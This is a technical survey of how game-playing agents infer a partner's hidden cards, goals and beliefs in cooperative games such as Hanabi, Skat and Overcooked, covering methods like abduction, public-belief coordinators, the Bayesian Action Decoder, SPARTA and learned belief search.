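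The player searches for the goal with the highest likelihood rather than fully applying Bayes' rule, so if two colors explain the partner's movements almost equally well, it still acts on one and ignores the other. Swapping the goals also puts the player's true goal where the partner would have only a guess. The simulated partner therefore knows the player's goal, which the real partner may not have worked out yet, particularly early in the game.

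Over five training runs, players with this method earned more in the coin game than both players with no model of the partner and players whose networks learned to predict the partner's next action without inferring a goal. Raileanu and colleagues report that the method also helped in competitive games. But the two players had learned the game together, so each player's own policy was probably a fair guide to the other's. With a partner who had learned to pursue the same goal differently, the search would still return a goal, but it might be the wrong one.

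### Working backwards from shared rules

A team that has written down its rules of play doesn't need to estimate how its members choose. Anyone who knows the rules can look for facts that, under those rules, would have led to the observed action. Logicians call this abduction. If $\varphi$ leads to $\psi$ under a rule, and a player observes $\psi$, then $\varphi$ is only a possible explanation, because something else might also lead to $\psi$.

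Montes, Osman and Sierra (2022), in *Combining Theory of Mind and Abduction for Cooperation Under Imperfect Information*, built Hanabi players that reason in this way. In their example, Alice tells Cathy that one of her cards is red, at a point when the red stack needs a 4. Cathy then goes through these steps:

1. She sets aside the facts that Alice can't see, such as Alice's own cards, and keeps the shared rules and everything she knows that Alice knows.
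2. She searches for facts about her own hand that would make the rules tell Alice to name red.
3. She removes whatever she already knew from each explanation, and rejects any explanation that contradicts what she knows.
4. She joins the remaining explanations with "or" and adds the result to her knowledge. Here only one is left, which is that the red card is a 4.

On her own turn, Cathy goes through the team's rules in order of priority. If a rule depends on cards she can't see, she checks every possibility consistent with what she knows, and follows the rule only if it leads to the same action in all of them.

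Montes and colleagues ran 500 games for each team size from two to five players. They deliberately used simple rules, without advanced conventions such as the finesse, and their teams scored below the best Hanabi programs. In most games at every team size, the players earned more than half a point per hint. The researchers compare this with a player who needs two hints to identify each card, one for color and one for rank.

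That is weak evidence for abduction, because a single hint can describe several cards and a player can often play a card safely without knowing both its color and rank. A better test would have been to run the same rules with abduction turned off, just as Osawa turned off the simulation.

If the partner always follows the rules and the search finds every explanation, abduction rules out the same hands as the deterministic filter, but it doesn't assign probabilities to the hands that remain. Suppose again that Ann would name a lone red card only if it were a 1 or a 5. With abduction, Ben learns only that the card is one of the two, so if only the 1 is playable, he can't justify playing it. With Bayes' rule, he also learns that the chance of a 1 is 75%, and he might risk playing the card if the team has lives to spare. Abduction also can't use tendencies, such as a partner giving a certain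 hint 60% of the time in one state and 15% in another.

In return, Cathy needs no prior probabilities and no value for $\beta$, and she can state the reason for each conclusion. But she depends completely on the assumption that the whole team follows the same known rules. As Montes and colleagues point out, a player who breaks these rules will lead the others to a false conclusion. Cathy would add that conclusion to her knowledge as a fact, with no way to record any uncertainty about it.

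Reasoning with formal logic can also take a lot of computation. *A Logical Analysis of Hanabi* reports that the standard logic for reasoning about changing knowledge requires too much computation for modeling the game. The paper proposes a simpler logic that can describe how the players' knowledge develops, but checking whether a set of statements in it is consistent is still NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

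### Learning the model from records of play

Ben can also estimate his likelihoods from records of other players' choices. Exact positions rarely repeat in a card game, so in practice a neural network has to generalize from similar ones, as in Rebstock and colleagues' Skat program.

The records have to include the facts that were hidden during play. In *Theory of Mind for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Hanabi*, Fuchs, Chadwick and colleagues (2021) criticize an earlier bridge program for learning to interpret bids by looking at the other players' cards during training. Their Hanabi agents calculate the probability of each hand from the hints and the visible cards alone. This requires no private information or model of the partner, but the calculation doesn't use the partner's choice of one hint over another as evidence.

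Some networks estimate the hidden facts directly, without computing a likelihood. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) describes one for Overcooked, a video game in which players cook together. The researchers define a list of possible intentions, such as picking up an onion from the pile. During training, the game supplies the correct answers, and the network learns to estimate the probability of each intention from what it observes.

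Such a network also learns how common each intention was in its training data. If a new kitchen needs far fewer onions, the network may overestimate the probability that the partner intends to get one. With a separate likelihood, the observer could keep the model of the partner and change only the prior.

*ToM2Vec* (2026) trains a language model to produce a few vectors representing the partner's likely reasoning before choosing its own action. The tests covered several games, including Hanabi and Overcooked, and some partners came from model families that had not appeared in training. The vectors aren't limited to a predefined list of intentions, but a person can't read them as beliefs about particular cards or goals.

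Records from many players describe the average player, who may not resemble the actual partner. Suppose half of all bridge players always play the higher of two equal cards and the other half always play the lower. Each card will appear in the records half the time, and the calculated chance that a played queen was alone will be 2/3. That figure is right for a stranger but wrong for every individual in the records, whose habit makes the chance either 1/2 or 1. To do better, the observer has to learn this partner's habit over several deals.

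### Inferring hidden objects and goals in physical tasks

When partners cook or build something together, the rules of the task eliminate many possibilities without any need to consider motives. Groholski, Gu and Gopalan (2026), in *Dynamic Task Allocation with Dialogue*, used a version of Overcooked in which each of two agents sees only its own part of the kitchen and a shared counter. If chopped lettuce appears on the counter, the other agent's hidden side must have a place to chop. It must also have a supply of lettuce, unless someone saw that agent collect the lettuce. The program gives these conclusions a probability of 1. They are grounded information because they would hold even if the partner had chopped the lettuce for no reason.

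The program separately infers what the partner means to do next, using the softmax formula. For each way of dividing up the tasks, it calculates how useful the observed actions would have been, and it gives more weight to divisions that make those actions more useful. It takes its $\beta$ of 1.3 from earlier work on Overcooked. If it is still too uncertain, it sends the partner a message.

The messages made little difference when the agents could see the whole kitchen, because each could usually see what the other was doing. When half the kitchen was hidden, agents that exchanged messages finished 18 time steps sooner on average than agents that relied on observation alone. The experiment was small, with two kitchens and six runs per condition, and sending a message didn't use up a turn or a limited resource, as giving a hint does in Hanabi.

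In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues, 2026), a person and a robot built a structure out of colored pieces. Each had a picture of how the finished structure should look from their own side, and neither could see the other's picture. The robot asked a language model what a person with each possible picture would plausibly do, then asked how well the person's actual moves matched, and used those answers as likelihoods. Applying the softmax formula might have required the robot to solve a separate planning problem for each picture.

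Five people each worked with three versions of the robot. They needed 5.2 steps on average with the full version and 6.4 with a version that did not estimate their picture. The third version, trained by reinforcement learning, averaged 10.2 steps, but four of the five people gave up on it, so this is not the average number of steps needed to finish. The robot initially assigned a 25% probability to each of four pictures, and its average probability for the right one rose after each of its two updates.

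Five people are too few to establish a difference of 1.2 steps, and the robot's estimate also drew on what they said. The likelihoods are a language model's judgments of how well the moves fit a picture, not measured frequencies, so a score twice as high may not mean the moves were twice as probable. Each score also covers the person's whole history of moves. If the robot multiplies that score into a belief that already reflects the earlier moves, it counts them twice.

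Even a good prediction may add little if an agent already knows its partner's situation. *Observe, Share, or Predict?* (2026) studied teams of language-model agents that could share what they saw but not their plans. The agents coordinated better when they received structured information about the partner's current state, and asking them to predict the partner as well did not reliably improve on this. According to the study, accurate predictions do not necessarily show insight into what the partner knows or wants, because an agent can score well by predicting that its partner will continue what it is already doing.

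## Beliefs that every player can compute

To work out how likely Ann's hint was for each hand he might hold, Ben has to know what she believed about her own cards, since a player who thinks she has a playable card may play it instead of giving a hint. Her belief depends on how she interpreted Ben's earlier actions, which depends on what she thought he believed about his cards, and so on back to the first turn. Reasoning forward about how a hint will be interpreted never ends, because Ann chooses a hint according to how she expects Ben to interpret it, Ben interprets it according to how he thinks she chooses her hints, and she has to allow for that too.

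A single player with an incomplete view can plan using only a belief about the hidden state, because everything they know about that state came through their own observations. With two players, that belief is not enough. As Garrido-Merchán (2026) explains in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, each player must also predict what the other will do, which depends on a history that only the other has seen.

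### Beliefs about beliefs

One response is to model the nesting directly, as *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011) does with the interactive POMDP. An ordinary POMDP describes one agent with an incomplete view of the state. The interactive version adds a model of the other agent, including that agent's beliefs, to the state.

In practice the nesting has to stop somewhere, so researchers build it up in levels. At level 0, Ben has a belief about the cards and treats Ann's moves as random noise. At level 1, he has a belief about the cards and about Ann's level-0 belief. In general, a player at level $\ell$ assigns probabilities to combinations of the form

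$$(s,\; b_{\ell-1},\; \theta)$$

where $s$ is the physical state, $b_{\ell-1}$ is the partner's belief one level down, and $\theta$ is anything else about the partner that affects their behavior, such as their goals. Ben's level-1 belief is therefore a probability distribution over probability distributions.

After each turn, Ben goes through every model of Ann that he considers possible. For each one, he works out what she would have done, compares this with what he observed, and then works out what she would have seen and how her belief would have changed. The first step requires him to solve her planning problem. *Neural Amortized Inference for Nested Multi-agent Reasoning* (2023) describes the resulting circularity, in which inferring someone's beliefs requires planning from their point of view, and planning requires inferring beliefs.

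If Ben considers $M$ models at each level, reasoning at level $\ell$ requires solving on the order of $M^\ell$ ordinary POMDPs. With ten models and three levels, that is about a thousand POMDPs, each of them hard to solve. Without a cutoff on the number of levels, a computer can approach the correct belief but never reach it, while a cutoff may leave Ben unable to predict a partner who reasons more deeply than he does.

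Hoang and Low (2013), in *Interactive POMDP Lite*, point out that the nesting also worsens two other problems: the space of possible beliefs is enormous, and the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of turns planned ahead. They avoid most of this by assuming that the other agent can see the whole state and thinks everyone else can too. Their method then runs in polynomial time, and the assumption is reasonable for agents with good sensors. But in Hanabi, a player who made this assumption would think her partner could see his own cards, so she would have no reason to give him a hint.

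Interactive POMDPs were designed for agents that may have different goals and no prior agreements. A team that can agree on its policies before the game can use a simpler method.

### A coordinator who sees only public information

In *Decentralized stochastic control*, Mahajan and Mannan (2013) work out what form a single calculation must take to determine how every player acts. Each of them must be able to carry it out, so it can use only information that all players have. If it produced only an action for each player, the players would ignore their private information. It must therefore produce a function for each player that maps their private information to an action.

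Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2012), in *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*, make this precise by imagining a coordinator who sees only the public information $c_t$. The coordinator cannot tell Ann to name red, because whether that is a good idea depends on Ben's hand, which the coordinator can't see. Instead, the coordinator issues a partial policy $\gamma_t^i$ to each player $i$, listing an action for every private state the player might be in. Control theorists call it a prescription. The player looks up their actual private state $p_t^i$ and takes the action listed there:

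$$a_t^i = \gamma_t^i(p_t^i)$$

Everyone sees the action. The coordinator knows the partial policy, so it can rule out every private state for which the policy lists a different action. The result is the new public belief, which the coordinator uses to choose the next partial policies.

The players don't need an actual coordinator. In *Solving Common-Payoff Games with Approximate Policy Iteration*, Sokota, Lockhart and colleagues (2021) suggest imagining that each player carries an identical copy of the coordinator. The copies receive the same public information, so they always issue the same instructions. This ends the regress, because Ann can calculate the public belief herself instead of estimating how Ben will calculate it.

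Ann can see Ben's hand, but she has to track the public belief as though she couldn't. She uses what she sees only when she looks up her action. Ben can privately improve on the public belief about his hand by ruling out cards he sees in Ann's hand.

Both players can know something without it being public. Suppose Ben works out that he holds the red 5 by counting cards, including those in Ann's hand. Ann can see his red 5, so both of them know what the card is. But she can't see her own hand, so she doesn't know that Ben has worked it out. The card is therefore still uncertain in the public belief.

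Using public information in this way can also shorten the search for a good policy. In an example from Nayyar and colleagues, two controllers share one binary observation, each also has a private binary observation, and each chooses between two actions. A complete policy lists an action for each of the four combinations of shared and private observation, so each controller has $2^4 = 16$ policies and the pair has $16 \times 16 = 256$. The coordinator considers the two values of the shared observation separately. For each value, a controller has $2^2 = 4$ partial policies and the pair has $4 \times 4 = 16$, so the coordinator compares only $16 + 16 = 32$ pairs.

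Players following a partial policy can also ignore their private information. Garrido-Merchán imagines two rescuers looking for a victim who is equally likely to be behind the left or right door. Each gets a private signal that is correct 80% of the time. They score 10 if both choose the correct door and −10 if both choose the wrong one. If they lose 2 points for choosing different doors, they should follow their signals, for an average of 5.36. If they lose 20, following the signals averages −0.4, and they do better by agreeing to enter the same door whatever their signals, which averages 0. Their choice of door then reveals nothing about their signals.

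### Why the team loses nothing

Nayyar and colleagues prove that players are not at a disadvantage when they rely on a coordinator with so little information. Their proof translates the players' policies into policies for the coordinator, and the coordinator's policies into policies for the players.

Any policy for Ann that depends on both public and private information becomes a partial policy once the public information is fixed, because only her private information can still change her action. Mahajan and Mannan illustrate this with the function $f(x,y) = x^2 + xy + y^2$. Fixing $x$ at 2 leaves $y^2 + 2y + 4$, a function of $y$ alone. The coordinator can issue Ann's partial policy each turn, and she will act exactly as she would under the original policy.

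Conversely, given any strategy for the coordinator, Ann can use the public information to work out which partial policy the coordinator would issue, and then apply it herself. She can also reconstruct the earlier partial policies, because she still has the public information that led to them. The players take the same actions in the same situations either way, so their expected score is the same. The best strategy for the coordinator therefore gives the best joint policy for the team.

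The coordinator faces an ordinary one-agent problem, where a belief is enough for planning. The players can therefore also replace the whole public history with the public belief without lowering the best score they can reach, as long as they all do so together. If Ben's policy still depends on details of the history that the public belief leaves out, Ann may need those details to predict him.

The proof requires the players to share one objective, to know how the game works, and to know each other's policies. They must have settled in advance which information becomes public and when, and they must never forget any of it. To keep the mathematics simple, Nayyar and colleagues also assume finitely many states, observations and actions. Two-player Hanabi meets these conditions if the players have agreed on their policies. If Ann is a stranger, Ben doesn't know which partial policy she is using,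 so he can't do the update.

The problem is still hard with this approach, because the number of partial policies grows very quickly. A player with $k$ possible private states and $m$ actions has $m^k$ partial policies. In Garrido-Merchán's examples, two players with four private states and three actions each have 6,561 combinations of partial policies. Three players with eight private states and four actions each have about $2.8 \times 10^{14}$ combinations, and the coordinator has to choose among them every turn. In Hanabi, Ben's hand can be any of about nine million sequences of five cards, and Ann's partial policy assigns one of up to 20 actions to each sequence.

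### The Bayesian Action Decoder

Foerster and colleagues brought the common-information approach to a game of this size in 2019 with their Bayesian Action Decoder, or BAD. They call the coordinator's problem the public belief MDP. An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the agent can see the whole state. Here the state is the public belief $\mathcal{B}$ together with the other public information, so nothing in it is hidden from the coordinator. The coordinator's action is a partial policy $\hat\pi$, and its reward is the average over the private states $x$ that are still possible:

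$$r(\mathcal{B}, \hat\pi) = \sum_x \mathcal{B}(x)\, r(x, \hat\pi(x))$$

Each turn then goes as follows:

1. Every player gives the public belief and the other public information to an identical copy of a neural network. For any private observation that the active player might have, the network gives the probability of each action.
2. The players draw one action for each private observation, using a random seed that they shared before the game. Since they have the same seed, they all draw the same deterministic partial policy.
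3. The active player takes the action that this partial policy lists for what they actually see.
4. All players update the public belief by filtering out the private states for which the partial policy lists a different action.

During training, a program has to try different actions at random to discover good signals. But if Ann made her own random choices, Ben couldn't tell which hands would have led her to name red, so he would learn little from her hint. A shared seed lets the team keep trying random actions while every player knows which hands would lead Ann to name red.

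The network also treats each private observation separately. It only needs to output a probability for each action given each observation, rather than one for every partial policy, so its output grows in proportion to the number of observations.

Step 4 takes too much computation to do exactly. A two-player game of Hanabi starts with about $6.2 \times 10^{13}$ possible pairs of hands. BAD therefore stores a separate probability distribution for each card position, as though the cards were independent. To update these distributions, the program samples complete hands from the current belief. Suppose 200 of the sampled hands have a red 1 in the newest position, and the partial policy would have led to the observed hint in 150 of them. The program multiplies the likelihood of a red 1 in that position by 0.75. If another 200 hands have a red 3 there, and the policy would have led to the hint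 in only 10 of them, it multiplies the likelihood of a red 3 by 0.05. Foerster and colleagues used 3,000 sampled hands per update in training and 20,000 in the final tests.

For a card identity $f$ in position $i$, the program then computes

$$B(f_i) \propto C(f) \times H_i(f) \times L(f_i)$$

Here $C(f)$ is the number of copies not yet on the table, $H_i(f)$ is 1 if the hints allow that card in that position and 0 otherwise, and $L(f_i)$ is the likelihood accumulated from all the actions so far.

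These separate distributions can contradict each other. If only one blue 5 is left, two positions can't both have an 80% chance of holding it. BAD corrects for this by subtracting the copies that it expects to find in the other positions:

$$B^{k+1}(f_i) \propto \Big(C(f) - \sum_{j \neq i} B^k(f_j)\Big) \times H_i(f) \times L(f_i)$$

If one position has an 80% chance of holding the last blue 5, the program counts only 0.2 of a copy as available to the other positions. Changing the probabilities for one position affects all the others, so the program repeats the correction, 100 times per update in training. It also mixes in a small share of a belief that ignores the partner's choices, which keeps the calculation stable.

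The correction accounts for card counts but can't restore every connection between cards. Suppose a signal means that exactly one of Ben's two newest cards is playable, without indicating which. BAD can record a 50% chance for each card. But if it treats the cards as independent, it gives a 25% chance that both are playable and a 25% chance that neither is, even though the signal ruled out both possibilities.

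### One full update with two cards

Tiny Hanabi, the toy game with one card per player, is small enough to work through exactly. Ann and Ben each hold card 1 or card 2 with equal probability and see only their own. Ann chooses A, B or C, and then Ben chooses a, b or c. Sokota and colleagues give these payoffs for one version of the game:

| Ann's card | Ann's action | Points for a, b, c if Ben holds card 1 | Points for a, b, c if Ben holds card 2 |
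|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A or C | 10, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 10 |
| 2 | A | 0, 0, 10 | 10, 0, 0 |
| 2 | C | 0, 0, 0 | 10, 0, 0 |
| 1 or 2 | B | 4, 8, 4 | 4, 8, 4 |

At the start, the public belief gives each of the four possible deals a probability of 1/4. The coordinator issues Ann the partial policy "C with card 1, A with card 2". She holds card 2, so she plays A. The update is

$$P(\text{card 2} \mid \text{A}) = \frac{\tfrac12 \times 1}{\tfrac12 \times 0 + \tfrac12 \times 1} = 1$$

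The public belief is now that Ann holds card 2 and Ben is equally likely to hold either card. Ben knows his own card, but Ann's action didn't depend on it, so the public belief about it hasn't changed. The coordinator therefore gives Ben the partial policy "play c with card 1 and a with card 2". Ben holds card 1, so he plays c and the team scores 10.

Now suppose Ann still holds card 2 and still plays A, but the coordinator had given her a different instruction for card 1:

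| Ann's instruction for card 1 | Ann's instruction for card 2 | Chance that she holds card 2 after A | Best expected score after A | Best average over all deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | A | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| B | A | 1 | 10 | 9 |
| A | A | 1/2 | 5 | 5 |

In the bottom row, Ann would have played A with either card, so Ben learns nothing from her action. Whatever card he holds, his best choice is right only half the time. The rows differ only in what Ann would have done with card 1, but that difference changes the public belief, so the coordinator has to choose a whole partial policy and not just an action. A learning program that recorded only "card 2, action A" would have no data to explain why the same move earns 10 points in some games and averages 5 in others.

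### Results in the matrix game and in Hanabi

The matrix game is the small two-card game in which, as Foerster and colleagues found, beliefs brought most of the improvement over ordinary training. It has the same form as the example above, so BAD could compute its beliefs exactly. The researchers then trained the approximate version on two-player Hanabi. These were the results at the time, counting the cards on the stacks even when the team had lost all its lives:

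| Program | Average score | Perfect games |
|---|---|---|
| BAD | 24.174 | 58.6% |
| Network with memory, corrected card counts | 23.919 | 47.5% |
| Network with memory, simple card counts | 23.622 | 36.5% |
| FireFlower, written by hand | 23.37 | 52.6% |
| SmartBot, written by hand | 23.09 | 29.5% |

Under the published rules, BAD averaged 23.917. Its score was the best for two players when it appeared, though later programs have passed it.

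Foerster and colleagues report that BAD scored about 9 points higher than the best earlier learning programs. Very little of that gain can come from explicit beliefs about the partner's reasons, because their own networks with memory came within 0.6 points of BAD. Those networks received the earlier actions as input and could learn to interpret them without calculating a public belief. BAD scored 0.26 points higher than the better of these networks, but it also used a different kind of network, so that gap doesn't isolate the effect of the belief.

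Foerster and colleagues compared BAD's beliefs with the true hands and estimated that about 40% of the players' information came through conventions. They measured how much uncertainty remained about each card, first using only hints and card counts and then adding the Bayesian update. Elsewhere they describe the result as a 40% reduction in uncertainty, which is a different quantity. For example, a card might start with 4 bits of uncertainty, which hints and counting reduce to 2 and the Bayesian update then reduces by 40%, to 1.2. Conventions would have supplied 0.8 of the 2.8 bits learned, or 29%. The partner's choices carried a good deal of information on either reading, but the 40% is best treated as a rough figure.

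One convention was easy to spot. When a BAD player named red or yellow, the partner's newest card was usually playable, whatever its color, and the partner played it on the next turn more than 80% of the time. After white or blue, the partner discarded the newest card more than 25% of the time. Players tend to know least about their newest card, so a single hint that it is safe to play is valuable. All the best-performing agents that Foerster and colleagues examined used two colors to signal that the newest card was playable, although the rules of the game don't favor any color.

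David Wu, who wrote FireFlower, studied some of BAD's games and found subtler signals. BAD discards its newest card by default, so a player almost always acts at once to protect the partner's newest card if it is a 5 or the last copy of a useful card. When the player does anything else, the partner infers that the card is neither. But if the partner already has a card that both players know is safe to discard, protecting the newest card isn't urgent, so the partner doesn't draw this conclusion. In one game, a discard showed that a particular card in the partner's hand was almost certainly red, probably because the player would have acted differently if the card were another color.

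Wu also found mistakes near the end of games. In one game, the players knew or had confidently inferred all their playable cards and only needed to play them. Instead, one player gave a hint that made the partner's belief about a card less accurate, and the partner then discarded a useful 4. Wu suggested that such errors lower the average score too little for training to remove them. These observations come from a small number of games, and Wu couldn't work out the exact meaning of every hint.

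### What small games revealed about BAD

Nobody knows the best joint policy for a large game like Hanabi, so a high score there doesn't show how much BAD loses through its approximations. A computer can find the best policy for a small game by trying them all. Sokota and colleagues report that BAD can't solve even the version of Tiny Hanabi described above, where Ann has only nine partial policies.

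Treating cards as independent does no harm in that game, because each player has a single card and the two are dealt separately. The more likely cause is the way BAD learns its partial policies. Sokota and colleagues note that when a program chooses the action for each private observation separately and improves its choices in small steps, it may settle on a policy that is better than similar policies but not the best overall. Suppose Ann has learned to play A with card 1 and B with card 2. If Ben responds as well as possible, they average 9 points. Changing her action for card 2 to A lowers the average to 5, and changing it to C lowers the average to 7.5. Changing her action for card 1 to C leaves the average at 9. No single change helps, but playing C with card 1 and A with card 2 raises the average to 10.

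Sokota and colleagues tested five methods in which the players learn without a coordinator, including Hu and Foerster's, on the six games in the Tiny Hanabi collection. None solved more than four. Q-learning, a standard learning method, solved all six when run on the exact public belief MDP, so the public belief itself doesn't cause the failures.

For somewhat larger games, they developed cooperative approximate policy iteration (CAPI). For each public belief, a network proposes thousands of partial policies, up to 10,000 in the experiments. CAPI calculates each one's expected immediate reward and the public beliefs that could follow, then adds a learned estimate of those beliefs' value. It picks the best candidate and trains the network to propose similar ones. Because it compares partial policies as wholes, it can change Ann's actions for both cards at once.

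Sokota and colleagues tested CAPI on two games. In Trade Comm, two players each privately receive one of 12 items. Each in turn sends one of 12 signals, and then both secretly request a trade. They score 1 point if both requests correctly match the items, and 0 otherwise. Twelve signals are just enough to identify every item, but players without a code can expect only 1/144 of a point. In Abstracted Tiny Bridge, each player holds one of 12 hands, and their bids have to describe the hands while also settling the contract. The table shows how many of 32 training runs found a best possible joint policy:

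| Method | Trade Comm | Abstracted Tiny Bridge |
|---|---|---|
| CAPI | 30 | 18 |
| Each of five methods without a coordinator | 0 | 0 |

This comparison did not include BAD. CAPI can't replace BAD in Hanabi because CAPI tracks every private state that is still possible, which is manageable with 12 items or 12 bridge hands but not with millions of Hanabi hands.

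## Computing beliefs over millions of hidden states

At the start of a two-player game, an exact update requires Ben to work out what Ann would have done for each of about nine million possible hands. He then has to repeat this for the remaining hands after each of her later actions. If $\tau_{t-1}$ is a possible course of the game, $a$ is Ann's action and $o$ is what Ben observes next, then

$$B(\tau_t) \propto B(\tau_{t-1})\; \pi(a \mid \tau_{t-1})\; P(o \mid \tau_{t-1}, a)$$

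The rightmost factor comes from the rules of the game, such as which cards match a hint, and takes little computation. The middle factor is Ann's policy. If that policy is a neural network, the program has to run it once for each candidate hand. Most Hanabi networks also have a memory, so their output depends on everything they have processed since the first turn. The program therefore has to replay the game for each candidate hand, or store a separate copy of the network's memory for each one.

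### Exact filtering in SPARTA

Lerer, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Policies via Search in Cooperative Partially Observable Games*, showed that a computer can still do the exact update in two-player Hanabi, because hints and past actions soon rule out most hands. Their method, SPARTA, is the one behind the Facebook AI program described earlier. It starts from a blueprint, a policy that all players are commonly known to follow unless they have reason to deviate. In the simplest version only one player, here Ben, may deviate:

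1. Ben lists every hand he could be holding, with its probability given the card counts.
2. When Ann acts, he runs the blueprint for each hand on the list and deletes the hands for which it would have chosen a different action.
3. When he receives a hint or sees a new card, he deletes the hands that contradict it and adjusts the other probabilities.
4. On his own turn, he draws hands from the list. For each legal action, he simulates the rest of the game with both players following the blueprint, and averages the final scores.
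5. He takes the action with the highest average if it beats the blueprint's action by more than 0.05 points. Otherwise he follows the blueprint.

The program stops simulating an action once its average is clearly below the best one. This and the 0.05-point threshold together cut the number of simulations by a factor of ten.

Lerer and colleagues tested SPARTA with several blueprints, including the hand-written SmartBot, a network trained by ordinary Q-learning, and Hu and Foerster's Simplified Action Decoder. The table gives average scores for two players, with the share of perfect games in brackets:

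| Blueprint | No search | One player searches | Both players search |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmartBot | 22.99 (29.6%) | 24.21 (59.1%) | 24.46 (64.8%) |
| Q-learning | 23.45 (46.8%) | 24.30 (63.5%) | 24.49 (67.7%) |
| Simplified Action Decoder | 24.08 (56.1%) | 24.53 (71.1%) | 24.61 (75.5%) |

Most of the improvement comes from the first player's search. A network trained to imitate SmartBot with one searching player averaged 23.32 without searching, so it kept about a quarter of that gain.

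Lerer and colleagues also proved a limit on how much search can lower the expected score:

$$V_{\text{search}} - V_{\text{blueprint}} \ge -\frac{2T\Delta|A|}{\sqrt{N}}$$

Here $T$ is the number of turns, $\Delta$ the range of possible scores, $|A|$ the number of actions and $N$ the number of simulations per move. The possible loss shrinks towards zero as $N$ grows. But for a game with 60 turns, 25 points, 20 actions and 10,000 simulations per move, the formula limits the loss only to 600 points, so the practical case for search depends on the experiments.

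### When the partner searches too

The filter is exact only if Ann follows the blueprint. If she also searches, Ben will misread any move that her search changed. With SmartBot as the blueprint, two players who searched independently averaged between 13.69 and 24.18 points, depending on the settings. They did best when each allowed for some deviation by the other and left the blueprint only when doing so raised the expected score by at least 0.2 points. Even then, they scored slightly below a team with one searching player.

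To interpret Ann's move correctly, Ben has to repeat her search, down to the random numbers she used. He doesn't know which cards she saw in his hand, so he has to repeat it for every hand he might be holding. Each of these hands would have given Ann a different belief about her own cards, so he can't reuse the result from one hand for another. At the start of the game, this could take ten million times as much work as Ann's search.

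Ann has to do this work too, even though she knows which hand she saw. She needs to predict Ben's next search, which will depend on what she would have done with the other hands.

Lerer and colleagues made this manageable by letting the players postpone it. Suppose Ann searches on the first turn and then gives a hint. Ten million hands were possible before the hint, but perhaps only 100,000 are afterwards. The players wait until the number falls below an agreed limit and then reconstruct her search for the hands that remain. Until they have caught up, Ann may keep searching but Ben follows the blueprint. With SmartBot, a higher limit allowed more searches but soon became expensive:

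| Limit on hands to reconstruct | Turns with search | Simulations per game | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (one player searches) | 50% | 150,000 | 24.21 |
| 80 | 56% | 3 million | 24.30 |
| 400 | 65% | 13 million | 24.40 |
| 2,000 | 77% | 52 million | 24.46 |
| 10,000 | 86% | 180 million | 24.48 |

Even when both players search, SPARTA assumes that everyone returns to the blueprint after the current move, so it can't find a new signal that helps only if Ben also responds in a new way. To plan both moves together, a program would have to choose one of about 20 responses to each of about 20 possible moves, which gives $20^{20}$ combinations.

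*Scalable Online Planning via Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* (Fickinger, Hu and colleagues, 2021) avoids listing these combinations by briefly retraining the blueprint network for the current position. The network applies what it learns from one continuation to similar ones. In the joint version, retraining uses only the public belief, so each player could repeat it and get the same result, though in the experiments the program ran it once and gave the result to both players. The method's advantage over SPARTA was small in normal Hanabi but clear in a harder version with only two hint tokens.

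### Testing a sample of deals in Skat

A Skat player can face up to 2.8 billion possible states before the first card is played, which is too many to list. Rebstock and colleagues therefore computed likelihoods for only a random sample of 20,000 deals and rescaled the resulting weights within that sample. The sample will often omit the true deal, and the program must then rely on deals that resemble it.

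*Improving Search with Supervised Learning in Trick-Based Card Games* (2019) had earlier used a network to predict each card's location from the moves so far. Like BAD, this method treated the cards as independent, so it lost the connections between them. Weighting whole deals preserves those connections.

Rebstock and colleagues measured accuracy by dividing the program's chance of drawing the true deal by the chance under a uniform draw. If 1,000 deals are possible and the program gives the true one a probability of 2%, the ratio is 20. Policy-based inference had higher ratios than both earlier methods in every type of game, for both the lone player and the defending pair.

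It also improved play. In suit games, the most common kind, it gained 10.4 tournament points per game over a program that drew deals without any inference, and 9.1 of those points came from better defense. Defenders can draw inferences from a partner's play, but they also face more hidden cards, so the larger gain on defense doesn't show how much they learned from the partner. Compared with the card-by-card method, it gained 2.3 points per game in suit games but took about five times as long per move.

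A more accurate belief did not always lead to better play. Rebstock and colleagues also tested a program that was given the true deal, and in suit and grand games it did worse than the card-by-card method. This is probably because the program works out the best play for each deal as though everyone could see all the cards. With only the true deal to consider, it plans for opponents and a partner who know everything, whereas with many deals it at least has to find a move that works in most of them. SPARTA avoids this problem because the players in its simulations act only on what they would have seen.

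### Predicting the hand card by card

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Learned Belief Search*, replaced the list of hands with a neural network that generates likely ones. They let copies of the blueprint play each other and trained the network to predict a player's hand from what that player had observed. During training the simulator supplies the true hand. The network predicts the oldest card first, then each newer card given the ones already predicted:

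$$P(f_1, \dots, f_n \mid \tau^i) = \prod_{j=1}^{n} P(f_j \mid f_1, \dots, f_{j-1}, \tau^i)$$

Here $f_j$ is the $j$th card and $\tau^i$ is the player's own history. Each prediction depends on the earlier ones, so the network can represent the correlations between cards that BAD loses.

During play, the program samples hands from the network, discards any that contradict the visible cards or the hints, and searches as SPARTA does. It doesn't need to run Ann's policy for millions of hands, because the network learned from the training games which hands go with which actions.

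Two other changes save time. The blueprint's memory stores only public information, so the program doesn't have to replay the game for each hand. The program can also stop a simulation after a fixed number of moves and use the blueprint's own estimate of the points still to come. These are the results for a blueprint trained for 20 hours:

| Search by one player | Time per game | Average score |
|---|---|---|
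| None | under 1 s | 24.08 |
| SPARTA, exact belief | 215 s | 24.52 |
| Learned belief, simulations to the end of the game | 121 s | 24.42 |
| Learned belief, 16 moves | 47 s | 24.48 |
| Learned belief, 1 move | 6 s | 24.26 |

On average across three blueprints of different strengths, the 16-move version kept 91% of the gain from exact search and was 4.6 times as fast. The one-move version kept 55% and was 35.8 times as fast, though with the strongest blueprint it kept only 41%. Much of the speedup comes from the shorter simulations, since search with the learned belief was less than twice as fast as SPARTA when simulations ran to the end of the game.

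The learned belief has a larger advantage when players hold more cards. With six cards each, SPARTA took 1,747 seconds per game. The learned version took 42 seconds and kept 76% of the gain. With seven cards, SPARTA ran out of memory, but the learned version still raised the average score from 23.67 to 24.26 in a variant with at most four hint tokens.

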